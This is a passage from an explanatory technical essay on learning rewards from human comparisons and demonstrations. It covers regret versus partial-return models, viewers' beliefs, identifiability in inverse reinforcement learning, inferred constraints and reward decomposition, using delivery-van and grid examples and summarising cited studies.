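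Comparisons of short clips can also miss penalties that add up. In a variation on another example from Knox and colleagues, a van can finish its trip in one step worth −10 or in two steps with smaller penalties. Someone who ranks single steps without errors will prefer the steps with smaller penalties, whether they are worth −4 or −6 each. But the two-step route is better than the one-step route if it totals −8 and worse if it totals −12. A single comparison of the two complete routes would show which route is better.

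### A van, some coins and a sheep

To see which score people use, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, and some cells had a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that cost 1. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

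Fit was measured by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a model gave to the actual answer. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time scores 0.69. The partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57, equivalent to giving a typical answer a probability of about 54% and 57% respectively. Regret clearly fits better, but neither model comes close to explaining all of people's answers.

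A more direct test held the difference in partial return fixed to see whether people favored the clip that had improved the van's prospects more. They did, with rank correlations of around 0.3 or more at the two differences with enough data. People were therefore considering more than the rewards in the clips.

The practical effect depended on the amount of data. Knox and colleagues divided the answers into groups and learned a reward function from each. With about 18 to 90 answers per group, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model did. With about 180 or more, both always led to it. Knox and colleagues had also chosen some of the pairs to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without those pairs.

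The participants knew the map and the payoffs, and had instructions to maximise the van's earnings. The study therefore shows how people score clips when somebody has given them a goal and taught them how to pursue it, but not whether they had their own preferences about the route.

### Can this car be trusted near the cliff?

A viewer may also have beliefs about the driver's skill. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) uses an example much like the dispatcher's, with a short road along a cliff and a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but it may be a disaster for one that doesn't. Regret, as defined above, assumes the best possible driving after each action. The paper instead uses the driving that the viewer expects.

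They tested the idea with clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third saw no video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove legally on the same path for the same time, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

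With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. But everyone chose between the same clips, so something other than the clips' contents changed the answers.

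Dandekar and colleagues argue that the videos changed people's beliefs about the car. In written comments, those who had seen the crashes did rate its skills lower. But a crash video might also make people more averse to danger in general, which would be a change in what they want. Showing some participants a crash by a different car would help separate these two explanations.

### When a program mistakes advice for a goal

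If people answer by regret, the success of programs that assume partial return is surprising. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that such a program learns the *advantage* of each action, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), and treats it as a reward. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so a program that maximises the total still picks the best actions.

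In the treasure row with ordinary edges, a step right has an advantage of 0, a wait −1 and a step left −2. A robot with these rewards goes straight to the treasure. But the learned function doesn't show the treasure, because the step onto it gets 0 like any other step right. Anyone reading the function would conclude that the owner dislikes moving left and doesn't care about treasure, when in fact the owner cares only about the treasure.

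This also makes the robot fragile. Comparisons of equal-length clips don't determine the zero point, so the program might learn the same function with 1.5 added to every action. A step right then earns 1.5 and a step left loses 0.5, so the robot can gain 1 every two steps by going back and forth without ever collecting the treasure.

Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grids. They compared a program that used the learned function as a reward with one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which program would do better from the sign of the best loop's total and whether the right policy was to finish the task. Adding clips that ran past the end of the task, with rewards of 0 after it, moved the zero point closer to where it should be but didn't fully correct it.

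They suggest that chatbot training involves the same reinterpretation. People compare single replies, and training then uses the score learned from these comparisons as the reward for a reply. The score may instead measure how the reply compares with the best one available, given where the conversation could go.

A different mistake arises when people choose by bootstrapped return. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider people comparing single steps from the same state, and a program that assumes they choose by partial return and attaches rewards to states. They prove that, with unlimited data linking all the states, the learned reward equals the person's estimate of each state's value plus a constant. The program then rewards the van at every step it spends in a promising position.

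A small error of this kind can lead the program to choose a bad plan. In a van version of their example, an order reaches the depot with probability 1/30 each minute. The van then spends a minute on a toll bridge, which costs 1, and a minute at the gate, which earns 20, before returning to the depot. Working this way earns 0.59 per minute on average. If the program values a minute on the bridge at 1 instead of −1, it estimates that working earns 0.66 per minute and parking on the bridge earns 1. The van therefore parks there and loses 1 every minute, which is the worst average possible.

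### When the plans are complete

The formulas show why regret and return agree about complete plans that start in the same state and involve no chance. No reward is left to collect at the end, so the values of the final states are zero, and the value of the starting state cancels:

regret(B) − regret(A) = G(A) − G(B)

For complete plans, bootstrapped return also reduces to the ordinary return, provided the viewer agrees that nothing follows the end of the plan. Even someone who wrongly believes in the wrap-around can see that one complete plan reached the treasure in six steps and the other in eight.

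The drawback of comparing complete plans is that one answer covers every step. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses full trajectories for simulated answers, because scoring segments by partial return doesn't match how people judge them, and acknowledges that this makes it harder to work out which steps deserve credit. Shorter clips are a doubtful solution when the aim is to separate ends from means, since they make it easier to locate a preference but harder to know whether it is for the clip itself or for what the person expects to follow.

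A viewer's false beliefs can still matter if they judge decisions. Suppose a complete plan shows the robot at the left end, pushing against the wall once and then turning round. A viewer who adds up rewards takes off 1 for the wasted push. A viewer who believes in the wrap-around and judges each decision by that belief takes off nothing for the push, which they think should have led straight to the treasure, but takes off 2 for turning round.

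### Separating luck from judgement

Because of chance, regret and return can rank even complete plans differently. If the gamble's prize is 9, a recording that ends in a win has a return of 9, but the decision to gamble has a regret of 0.5. Someone who judges outcomes almost always prefers the lucky win to the safe action, while someone who judges decisions prefers the safe action, but only 62% of the time.

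This makes a dislike of dangerous roads harder to interpret in the dispatcher's case. Suppose again that each point of danger adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash. The researcher first shows recordings of two 30-minute trips that both ended safely. One went through the tunnel, with a danger of 1, and the other took a road with a danger of 5. The researcher then shows two recordings of trips on the dangerous road. The driver made the same decisions in both, but one trip ended safely and the other in a crash.

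| What the dispatcher judges | Cost of a crash | Dislike of the road itself, per point | Chooses the tunnel over the dangerous road | Chooses the safe trip over the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 700 | 0 | 50% | almost 100% |
| Outcomes | 700 | 0.7 | 94% | almost 100% |
| Decisions | 700 | 0 | 94% | 50% |
| Decisions | 350 | 0.35 | 94% | 50% |

The second comparison shows whether the dispatcher judges outcomes or decisions. If the dispatcher judges outcomes, the first comparison isolates dislike of the road, because both trips ended equally well. If the dispatcher judges decisions, the answers could come from either of the last two dispatchers, who answer identically although one cares only about crashes and the other also dislikes the road. To tell these two apart, the researcher would need roads that differ in unpleasantness but not in risk, or would have to train people to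 judge outcomes.

Real people may well mix the two. The delivery grid involved no chance, so it couldn't show which kind of judgement they prefer.

### What happens after the gate opens

A trip that is complete for the program may not be complete for the dispatcher, who may care about what happens after arrival. If the dispatcher believes that the shop opens at 9:30, they will prefer arriving at 9:20 to arriving at 9:40 because of what they expect to happen next. If the shop actually opens at noon, they have no reason for that preference, and a program that learned from it to reward early arrival has learned the dispatcher's mistaken belief about opening hours.

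One solution is to compare plans that finish in the same state. If both vans reach the gate at 9:20, the dispatcher expects the same things to follow from either trip. If a dispatcher who judges outcomes still prefers one trip, that preference is about the drive itself. This works only if the state includes everything the dispatcher thinks will matter later. If one road wears out the brakes and the recording doesn't include their condition, a belief about future repairs will look like dislike of that road.

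Matching the final states of two plans removes differences in results and in beliefs about them, so the comparison shows only which means the dispatcher prefers. To learn how much the dispatcher values results, a researcher has to vary them, and it helps if the dispatcher can see what each plan leads to. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after people have seen simulated consequences, so that the feedback depends less on their own predictions.

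### A theorem about goals and beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem gives conditions under which answers about segments reveal goals even when beliefs are wrong. The theorem has two axioms:

- **Reward representation.** Some reward function expresses the person's preferences between lotteries over endless trajectories. Loosely, the person prefers the lottery with the higher expected total reward.
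- **Alignment.** The person has some picture of how the future will unfold, consisting of a policy and a set of dynamics. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the endless future that begins with it, continued according to that picture. In this picture, how often each state occurs in the long run must not depend on where things start.

The theorem has two parts. First, there is a pair (r, V) whose bootstrapped return reproduces all the person's preferences between segments. Second, in any pair that does this, r also expresses the person's preferences between endless futures. The theorem holds even if the picture of the future is inaccurate. The proof compares segments with the same final state, so that V cancels, and shows that only one r fits, up to a positive multiple and a constant.

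Marklund and Van Roy also simulated two people who wanted a robot to go to the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew the walls were solid, and the other believed the robot could pass through them and emerge on the opposite side. They valued the other corners very differently and so chose different clips, but the program recovered the same reward function from both.

It took about 15,000 comparisons from each person to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. The grid has only 25 cells, and the delivery-van study collected 1,812 answers in total from all its participants. Marklund and Van Roy made the task harder by excluding pairs that ended in the same cell. Learning was faster when all clips ended in the same cell, especially if the person's expectations about the future varied a lot between cells.

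The axioms leave out some ordinary situations. The long-run condition rules out believing that some clips have permanent consequences, such as a crash after which the van never drives again. The theorem also assumes that watching a clip doesn't change what the person believes, but a viewer who sees the robot bump into the left wall might reasonably stop believing in the wrap-around. Marklund and Van Roy leave such learning as a possible extension.

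Separating r from V, where possible, separates goals from beliefs. This shows whether the dispatcher likes the cliff road for itself or for where it is thought to lead. But a dislike of narrow roads and a wish to arrive early both belong to r if the dispatcher has them for their own sake, so someone still has to decide which entries in r describe ends and which describe means.

The separation also depends on comparing clips with different starting points. Suppose every clip starts in the second cell of the treasure row. The viewer who believes in the wrap-around values the left end at 9. We could equally say that this viewer gets a reward of 3 for entering the left end, loses 3 for leaving it, and values its prospects at 6. Every clip from the second cell has the same score under both descriptions, so comparing these clips can't distinguish them.

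We could tell the two descriptions apart by comparing two clips that both end in the second cell. In the shorter clip, the robot steps there from the left end. In the longer one, it starts there, steps left and comes back. Under the first description, the shorter clip scores −1 and the longer one −2, and the viewer picks the shorter one 73% of the time. Under the second, the scores are −4 and −2, and the viewer picks the shorter one 12% of the time.

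This works only if people don't adjust for the starting position the way regret does. Marklund and Van Roy note that their model could easily include this adjustment. But if the program also has to learn the adjustment, the adjustment can absorb any potential shaping, and the two descriptions again become indistinguishable on clips that the grid permits. Marklund and Van Roy show that none of the three models reliably recovers people's goals if people judge by regret with false beliefs about the environment.

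It therefore matters whether people adjust for the start. Knox and colleagues think people rarely ignore it. Their correlation test can't settle this because it combined the values of the first and last states into a single number. A cleaner test would compare clips that have the same rewards and final state but start from positions of different value.

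## Does watching people in different environments separate the two?

Instead of asking people to compare clips, researchers can watch what people do and work out which rewards would explain it, an approach known as *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). In a single environment, this separates ends from means poorly, because someone who always takes the same road to the same place could want either the place or the road. But if an experimenter changes where the roads lead, people who want the place should switch roads, while people who want the road should stay on it.

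### What one map leaves open

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found a test for whether a reward function could explain someone's behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for people who never make mistakes and whose reward depends only on the state they are in. A reward function R explains a person's policy π exactly when, for every action a,

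(P(π) − P(a)) (I − γP(π))⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The tables P(π) and P(a) contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, under the person's policy and under action a. The last part, (I − γP(π))⁻¹R, lists the value of each state, or the total discounted reward the person collects from there on. So in every state, the expected value of the next state must be at least as high under the person's choice as under any other action.

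Many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to behave differently. The sum of two reward functions that pass also passes. For example, if a reward for being at the warehouse and a reward for being on the coast road each explain a driver's route, any mixture of the two also explains it.

### Rebuilding the roads

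Suppose two drivers reach a junction where the coast road leads to the warehouse and the inland road leads to a disused depot. Driver E cares about the end and gets a reward of 2 for reaching the warehouse. Driver M cares about the means and gets a reward of 2 for taking the coast road. If both make Bradley-Terry errors, each takes the coast road 88% of the time.

Engineers then rebuild the far ends of the roads so that the coast road leads to the depot and the inland road to the warehouse. Driver E now mostly goes inland, while driver M chooses between the roads as before.

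| Driver | Reward for the coast road | Reward at the warehouse | Takes the coast road before | Takes the coast road after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| E | 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| A mixture | 0.5 | 1.5 | 88% | 27% |

We can calculate the rewards from the percentages. If c is the reward for the coast road and w is the reward at the warehouse, the coast road's advantage is c + w before the rebuilding and c − w after it. For the third driver, 88% gives c + w = 2 and 27% gives c − w = −1, so c is 0.5 and w is 1.5.

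On the original map, drivers E and M differ only by potential shaping: moving E's reward of 2 from the warehouse back to the road that leads there gives M's rewards. Once the roads changed, a correctly shaped reward would give 2 for going inland, since that is now the way to the warehouse. M's reward stays on the coast road, so the rebuilding reveals that M differs from E. It wouldn't reveal the bridge reward from earlier, which is given for *reaching* the bridge, whichever roads lead there.

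Comparing complete plans can provide the same test without engineers having to change the roads. A dispatcher who compares "coast road to the depot" with "inland road to the warehouse" is judging combinations of route and destination that are missing from the observed trips. Someone who watches drivers has to wait until the roads change to see those combinations.

Drivers' choices also depend on what they believe. A driver who hasn't heard about the rebuilding will stay on the coast road however much they want to reach the warehouse, and will look just like driver M. All the IRL results below assume that people know the new environment, act on that knowledge, and want the same things as they did in the old one.

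### Twenty-seven experiments for a thousand places

Before asking how many changes of environment it would take to learn everything, Amin and Singh set aside what no change can reveal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state's reward, leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment. They call this *representational* unidentifiability and regard it as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. Anything else still unknown is due to having watched people in too few environments.

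The algorithm assumes that the experimenter can make any action lead to any place. It first pairs up the places and lets the person either stay in one or move to its partner. Someone who stays at the harbour when they could move to the quarry must like the harbour at least as much. One environment can contain all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best place. The algorithm finds the worst place the same way.

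It then uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, with places as the prizes. In each remaining place, the person chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that ends in either the best place or the worst. The next experiment makes the gamble less attractive if they take it and more attractive if they refuse. The odds at which they switch show where the place lies between the best and the worst.

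The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of places and ε is the permitted error. For a thousand places and an error of 1% of the range, we would need about ten experiments to find the best place, ten to find the worst and seven to measure all the others.

The assumptions are severe. The person makes no mistakes, the experimenter learns what the person would do in every state, and the reward depends only on the state. The reward can depend on being on the coast road, but it can depend on driving there at a reckless speed only if the state records speed. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to assume anyone could alter an environment so freely. If the experimenter has to choose from a fixed set of environments, they show that picking the most informative one each time takes at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

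They illustrate the more realistic case with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a cell x. It might care only about x, or it might also get a smaller reward from a cell y that it sometimes passes. Both explanations fit every move. After the experimenter moves some walls, the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding too. In a third maze, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. With a discount factor of 0.8, this would mean y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, as much as x.

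In simulations on mazes of 100 cells, one cell was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. On average, even the best method that used a single maze was off by more than 5 points on at least one cell.

### Two environments can be enough

People make mistakes, and these help here as they did with comparisons. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study people who choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. Formally, these people maximise their reward plus a bonus for varying their choices (*entropy regularisation*). The reward f(s, a) may depend on the action as well as the state, so it can describe how someone drives.

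They prove that if we know exactly how often a person takes each action in one environment, we can choose *any* value v(s) for each state and still find a reward function that explains the behaviour:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, λ measures how noisy the choices are, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state.

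With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the values of the states, so we don't know how much of an action's appeal comes from the action itself and how much from where it leads.

Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods fill this gap by tacitly assuming that people are short-sighted. At our junction, such a method would ignore where the roads lead and infer that both drivers have a liking of 2 for the coast road, which is true of driver M but not of driver E.

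Observing behaviour in a second environment can supply the missing values. Cao and colleagues prove that if two people share a reward function but face sufficiently different dynamics, or discount the future differently, their behaviour together determines the reward for every state and action up to a single constant.

Discounting separates the two because impatience makes a driver care less about the destination but no less about the road to it. If driver E gave the warehouse only half its weight because it comes later, E would take the original coast road 73% of the time instead of 88%. An equally impatient driver M would still take it 88% of the time. It may be hard to find two people who want exactly the same things but differ in patience. With one person, we could instead raise the chance that the trip is cancelled on the way, which has the same mathematical effect as impatience.

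A deadline can also help, because a driver near the end of a shift has less future to consider, so the choices depend more on the actions themselves. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour up to a known deadline can determine the rewards in a single environment, again up to a constant. This works only if the rewards stay the same over time, the researcher knows what the final state is worth, every state is reachable, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied trips.

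These results assume that the probabilities are known exactly. If the two environments are almost alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the estimated rewards, just as comparing nearly identical roads made drivers P and Q hard to tell apart.

### How different is different enough?

Cao and colleagues' definition of "sufficiently different" is hard to check in practice. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent test that a computer can run. For each action a, write the row of blocks

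[ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

where T₁(a) and T₂(a) contain the probabilities of moving between states in the two environments. Then stack the rows for all the actions into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of its rows that aren't combinations of others, is 2n − 1.

Suppose two towns each have a red road and a blue road leading out. In the first environment, the red roads loop back to the town they started from and the blue roads lead to the other town. In the second, the red and blue roads swap destinations. The towns are the two states, so the matrix needs a rank of 3, which it has. Watching people in both environments therefore shows how much they like each road out of each town. If the two environments were identical, the rank would be 2 and we would learn nothing new from the second.

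The test is often easy to pass. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random examples with 18 states and five actions, and all passed. So did two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often moves went astray (40% of the time in one and 20% in the other). But passing means only that unlimited data would be enough. If the researcher has estimated the movement probabilities, the matrix has to pass by a margin that depends on how large the error in those estimates could be.

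Rolland and colleagues prove that watching people in any number of environments can't fully identify the reward if the state includes something that people can't influence, such as the weather. A driver who enjoys sunshine enjoys it equally on every road, so the driver's choice of road doesn't reveal it. This hardly matters for predicting what the driver will do, and the paper gives a weaker test for prediction. Rewards learned in two environments lead to the best behaviour in a third if and only if watching people in the third would not narrow the rewards down further. In a simulated grid with wind, four environments with different winds were enough to predict behaviour under other winds.

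Fixing in advance which features the reward depends on helps too. Rolland and colleagues also simulated a company deciding how much to invest while its productivity varied for reasons beyond its control. The full reward wasn't identifiable, but once they assumed it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover all three weights exactly.

### Letting the program pick the map

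Each environment a researcher adds requires more demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use a program to select where to collect demonstrations next. It goes through a list of possible environments in turn until its estimate of the rewards is reasonably reliable. It then repeatedly picks the environment that can add the most information about the rewards, where the best behaviour depends strongly on rewards it has so far estimated poorly.

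They prove that the loss from acting on the learned rewards in the worst environment on the list shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Adding environments to the list can lengthen the first phase but doesn't slow this rate. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the program knows how noisy the person's choices are. In other environments, some loss may remain however many demonstrations the program collects, because behaviour there may depend on rewards that none of the listed environments reveal.

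The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a test with 100 random mazes, each containing three goals of different value. A program that chose its mazes did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took them in turn did after 100. However, the program that chose its mazes skipped the first phase, which the proof requires. A version that included this phase caught up only after about 60 demonstrations.

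The gain from choosing which environments to watch people in depends on the environments available. Choosing made no difference when all ten revealed the same things. Villin and colleagues also had the program choose among ten that differed unevenly, then tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was about a third lower than when the program took the ten in turn.

The program often chose mazes that nobody could solve. In an open maze with all its goals walled off, the simulated person wandered evenly, which showed that no ordinary cell was more attractive than another. Removing the goal while leaving everything else in place is a good way to look for preferences about means. If our warehouse closed, driver E would take each road half the time, while driver M would still take the coast road 88% of the time.

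### When the average hides the outcome

All the positive results above assume that the reward doesn't also depend on where an action happens to lead. Skalse and colleagues prove that without this assumption, rewards learned in one environment may be useless in another.

Suppose the coast road gets the van to the warehouse on time 80% of the time. The driver's reward is 10 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, so the road is worth 8 on average. A wrong reward function, with 0 for arriving on time and 40 for arriving late, also averages 8 and would lead to exactly the same behaviour. Then a bypass opens on the coast road, and the van is always on time. The road is now worth 10 to the driver, but 0 under the wrong function. If the inland road is worth 5, a van that follows the wrong function will switch to it even though the coast road has improved.

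Their Theorem 4.2 starts with the true reward function, a training environment, a new environment and *any* function L(s, a). It shows that some other reward function gives every action the same average reward as the true one in the training environment, but an average reward of L(s, a) in the new environment wherever the two environments' dynamics differ. If they differ almost everywhere, the training data put almost no limits on what the program may infer about rewards in the new environment.

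The theorem covers any data that could be computed from a Q-function, which gives the expected total reward after each action. That includes demonstrations by people who choose perfectly and people who make the usual kinds of random mistakes. More environments would help, because the wrong function would have to match the averages in all of them.

The theorem doesn't cover comparisons of trajectories in which people judge the return. Someone who sees one recording of the van arriving on time and another of it arriving late will nearly always prefer the first, which rules out the reward of 40 for lateness. As we saw, unlimited noisy comparisons of complete trajectories leave open only certain kinds of shaping and the rewards for unreachable steps. The learned rewards should therefore still work when the roads change, as long as every step in the new environment was reachable in the old one.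 This is an advantage of comparing plans over watching people.

The advantage disappears if people judge decisions instead of outcomes. Regret can be computed from a Q-function, so the theorem applies to these answers as well.

### Is it a price or a ban?

Every dislike discussed so far could be outweighed by a large enough benefit, but some preferences about means are rules. A driver may refuse to take a shortcut through a school playground without considering how many minutes it would save.

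If the shortcut is worth 3 to a driver who makes no mistakes, a penalty of 5 for crossing the playground, a penalty of 500 and a ban will all keep the driver out. Someone watching this trip can't tell which of the three applies. If the shortcut is worth 8, a driver with a penalty of 5 will take it and come out 3 ahead, but a driver with a ban still won't.

Mistakes blur this slightly. The table shows how often drivers who make Bradley-Terry errors take the shortcut.

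| What the driver has against the playground | Shortcut worth 3 | Shortcut worth 8 | Shortcut worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty of 5 | 12% | 95% | almost 100% |
| A penalty of 12 | 0.01% | 2% | almost 100% |
| A ban | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A penalty of 5 is small enough to show up in the first column, but we would have to watch about 8,000 trips to see the second driver cross the playground once. Increasing the benefit of the shortcut is much quicker. This test can rule out an absolute ban but can't prove one. A driver who takes the shortcut for 8 has no such ban, but one who refuses 20 might have accepted 30. The motorway survey had the same problem with people who always chose the safest route.

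The test also has to raise the stakes without changing what the driver objects to, so offering a bonus for arriving early would work better than putting a child in the van. This is easy when people compare imaginary plans, because nobody has to pay the bonus or drive through a playground.

### A rule that looks like a penalty

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study people who maximise reward while keeping the average amount of something undesirable, such as danger, below a limit. They show that if people also prefer varied choices in the way Cao and colleagues assume, then for any one such task, some penalty per unit of danger would produce exactly the same behaviour without the limit. Observing behaviour in one task therefore cannot distinguish a limit from a penalty.

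Their smallest example has two actions, which we can treat as two roads. A driver values the cliff road at 2 more than the valley road and would take it 88% of the time, but a company rule limits it to three trips in four, so the driver takes it 75% of the time. A program that isn't given this rule infers an advantage of only 1.1, as if the driver subtracted a penalty of 0.9 for the danger.

That penalty gives correct predictions only for this task. If the company drops the rule, the program still predicts that the driver will take the cliff road 75% of the time, but the driver goes back to 88%. If the rule stays but the advantage of the cliff road rises from 2 to 4, the program predicts 96%, but the driver stays at 75%.

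Telling the program about the rule removes the false penalty, but the program then can't tell how much the driver prefers the cliff road. The driver would take it on exactly three trips in four whether its advantage were 1.1, 2 or 200. When a rule keeps people from doing more of something, their choices don't show how much they want it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that learned rewards are reliable under slightly different dynamics and any other limit only if the program has found the true rewards up to a constant. Watching people in one environment isn't enough to find them if the rewards may take any form, but it can be enough if they are a weighted sum of suitable features.

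### Learning the rules from several errands

In that work, the program starts with the rules and has to find the rewards. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) instead give the program the reward for each task and have it find a rule that applies to all of them, such as not breaking plates whether the task is making toast or washing up. They reason that if people pass up something that would have earned more reward, a rule probably forbids it.

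Watching someone do one task gives too little evidence, because a program can explain their behavior by assuming that whatever they didn't do is forbidden. If a driver goes only to the warehouse, the program may infer that the bakery is off limits. Watching the driver buy bread there would correct that mistake.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls but had a rule against it, and a program had to infer where the walls were. The program learned from one task at first, and it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning from each task separately and combining the ten answers also failed. The program recovered most of the maze when it looked for a single set of walls that explained all ten tasks.

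The method also lets the penalty for breaking the rule differ from task to task, as we should expect of a ban. Keeping a driver out of the playground takes a penalty of more than 3 when the shortcut is worth 3, and more than 8 when it is worth 8. Ordinary IRL would fit one penalty to every task. But the method assumes that a rule exists, so its success doesn't show that a rule explains the behaviour better than a fixed penalty would.

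Kim and colleagues prove that the exact rule can be found if there are as many sufficiently different demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action, and the rule holds all of them back. They consider this condition too strong to expect in practice. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed source, fewer demonstrators are enough to learn a rule that, on average, keeps the program about as safe as the demonstrators in new tasks from that source.

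### Gains that people passed up

Collecting examples of people breaking a rule may be dangerous. Zhang, Chou and Chiu's *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026) describes a program that learns rules only from people who obey them. The program first learns from the demonstrations how the vehicle moves. It then takes short stretches of a demonstration, makes small random changes to the controls and predicts what would have happened. If a changed version would have earned more reward, including the reward expected after the stretch ends, the program treats it as breaking the rule.

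This inference is valid if the demonstrator did as well as anyone could within the rules and the predictions are exact. Any better alternative must then break a rule, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. Zhang and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold perfectly and use the examples as approximate evidence.

They compared the program with an earlier method that also received data from trips that might have broken the rules. In four simulated mazes, they measured accuracy as the overlap between the truly forbidden area and the area marked as forbidden, divided by the total area the two covered. The new program averaged 0.71 and the earlier method 0.43. In five simulated robot tasks, robots trained with the new program's rules broke the true rules between 35% and 97% less often. The robots still broke the true rules sometimes, and in three of the tasks they also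 earned less reward.

In the main version of the method, the program must be given the reward, and it treats every gain that someone passes up as evidence of a ban. Suppose it assumes that all drivers are rewarded for reaching the warehouse. After the rebuilding, driver M gives up that reward by staying on the coast road, so the program may infer that the inland road is forbidden. In fact, M just likes the coast and would go inland for a large enough bonus.

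## Can a learned reward be split into ends and means afterwards?

Whether a program learns from comparisons or from watching people, it usually ends up with a single reward function. It would be convenient to divide that function into a part for results and a part for ways of reaching them, without going back to anyone with more questions. Researchers call this *reward decomposition*, and the obstacle to it takes one line of algebra. If a reward r is the sum of r₁ and r₂, then for any function f

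r = r₁ + r₂ = (r₁ + f) + (r₂ − f)

Both splits have the same total, so they predict the same choices. On the dispatcher's three roads, we can let f be 0.1 for every minute of travel:

| Road | Total | Time part | Danger part | Time part plus f | Danger part minus f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | −4.7 | −4.0 | −0.7 | 0 | −4.7 |
| Main | −5.1 | −3.0 | −2.1 | 0 | −5.1 |
| Cliff | −5.5 | −2.0 | −3.5 | 0 | −5.5 |

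The first split describes a dispatcher in a hurry, and the second describes one who doesn't care about time.

We could require one part to depend only on arrival time and the other only on danger. This doesn't help here, because the last column equals −4.5 − 0.2 × danger, which depends only on danger. It helps once the tunnel opens, because the tunnel is as safe as the valley road but has a total of −3.7 instead of −4.7, and no function of danger alone can give both totals. If every combination of danger and arrival time is available, f must be constant, as in conjoint measurement.

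But this works only because somebody has listed which features are ends and which are means. Without such a list, a method needs some other assumption to choose among the possible splits, and the meaning of the parts depends on that assumption.

### Splitting a trip into steps

One way to split the score of a complete trip is by time, giving each step its own reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, prove a lemma about when this is possible. Take any score r(τ) for complete trajectories, and imagine that each trajectory occurs with probability proportional to

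p(s₁) × exp r(τ) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × p(s₃|s₂, a₂) × …

The p terms are the probabilities of the starting state and of each move between states. If some policy that looks only at the current state produces exactly these probabilities, then r(τ) is a sum of rewards for single steps.

The proof is short. The probability of a trajectory under the policy π contains the same p terms, so they cancel and leave exp r(τ) equal to a constant c times the product of the action probabilities π(a|s). Taking logarithms gives the reward for each of the T steps:

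r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + (1/T) ln c

The dispatcher who likes variety fails this test. If a trip that mixes the coast road and the motorway scores 1 and any other trip scores 0, each of the two mixed trips should occur 37% of the time and each of the other two 13%. A driver who ignores the first leg when choosing the second can't produce these frequencies. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because when chance affects where the van goes, a score can be a sum over steps even though no policy passes the test.

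When the lemma does apply, we still can't tell from the steps which rewards are for ends. Driver E cared only about reaching the warehouse and took the coast road there 88% of the time. The formula gives the coast road a reward about 2 higher than the inland road (ln 0.88 − ln 0.12). It gives the warehouse and the depot equal rewards, because the driver has no choice left to make on arrival. Apart from constants, these are the rewards of driver M, who cared only about the road.

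### Rewards that can be collected separately

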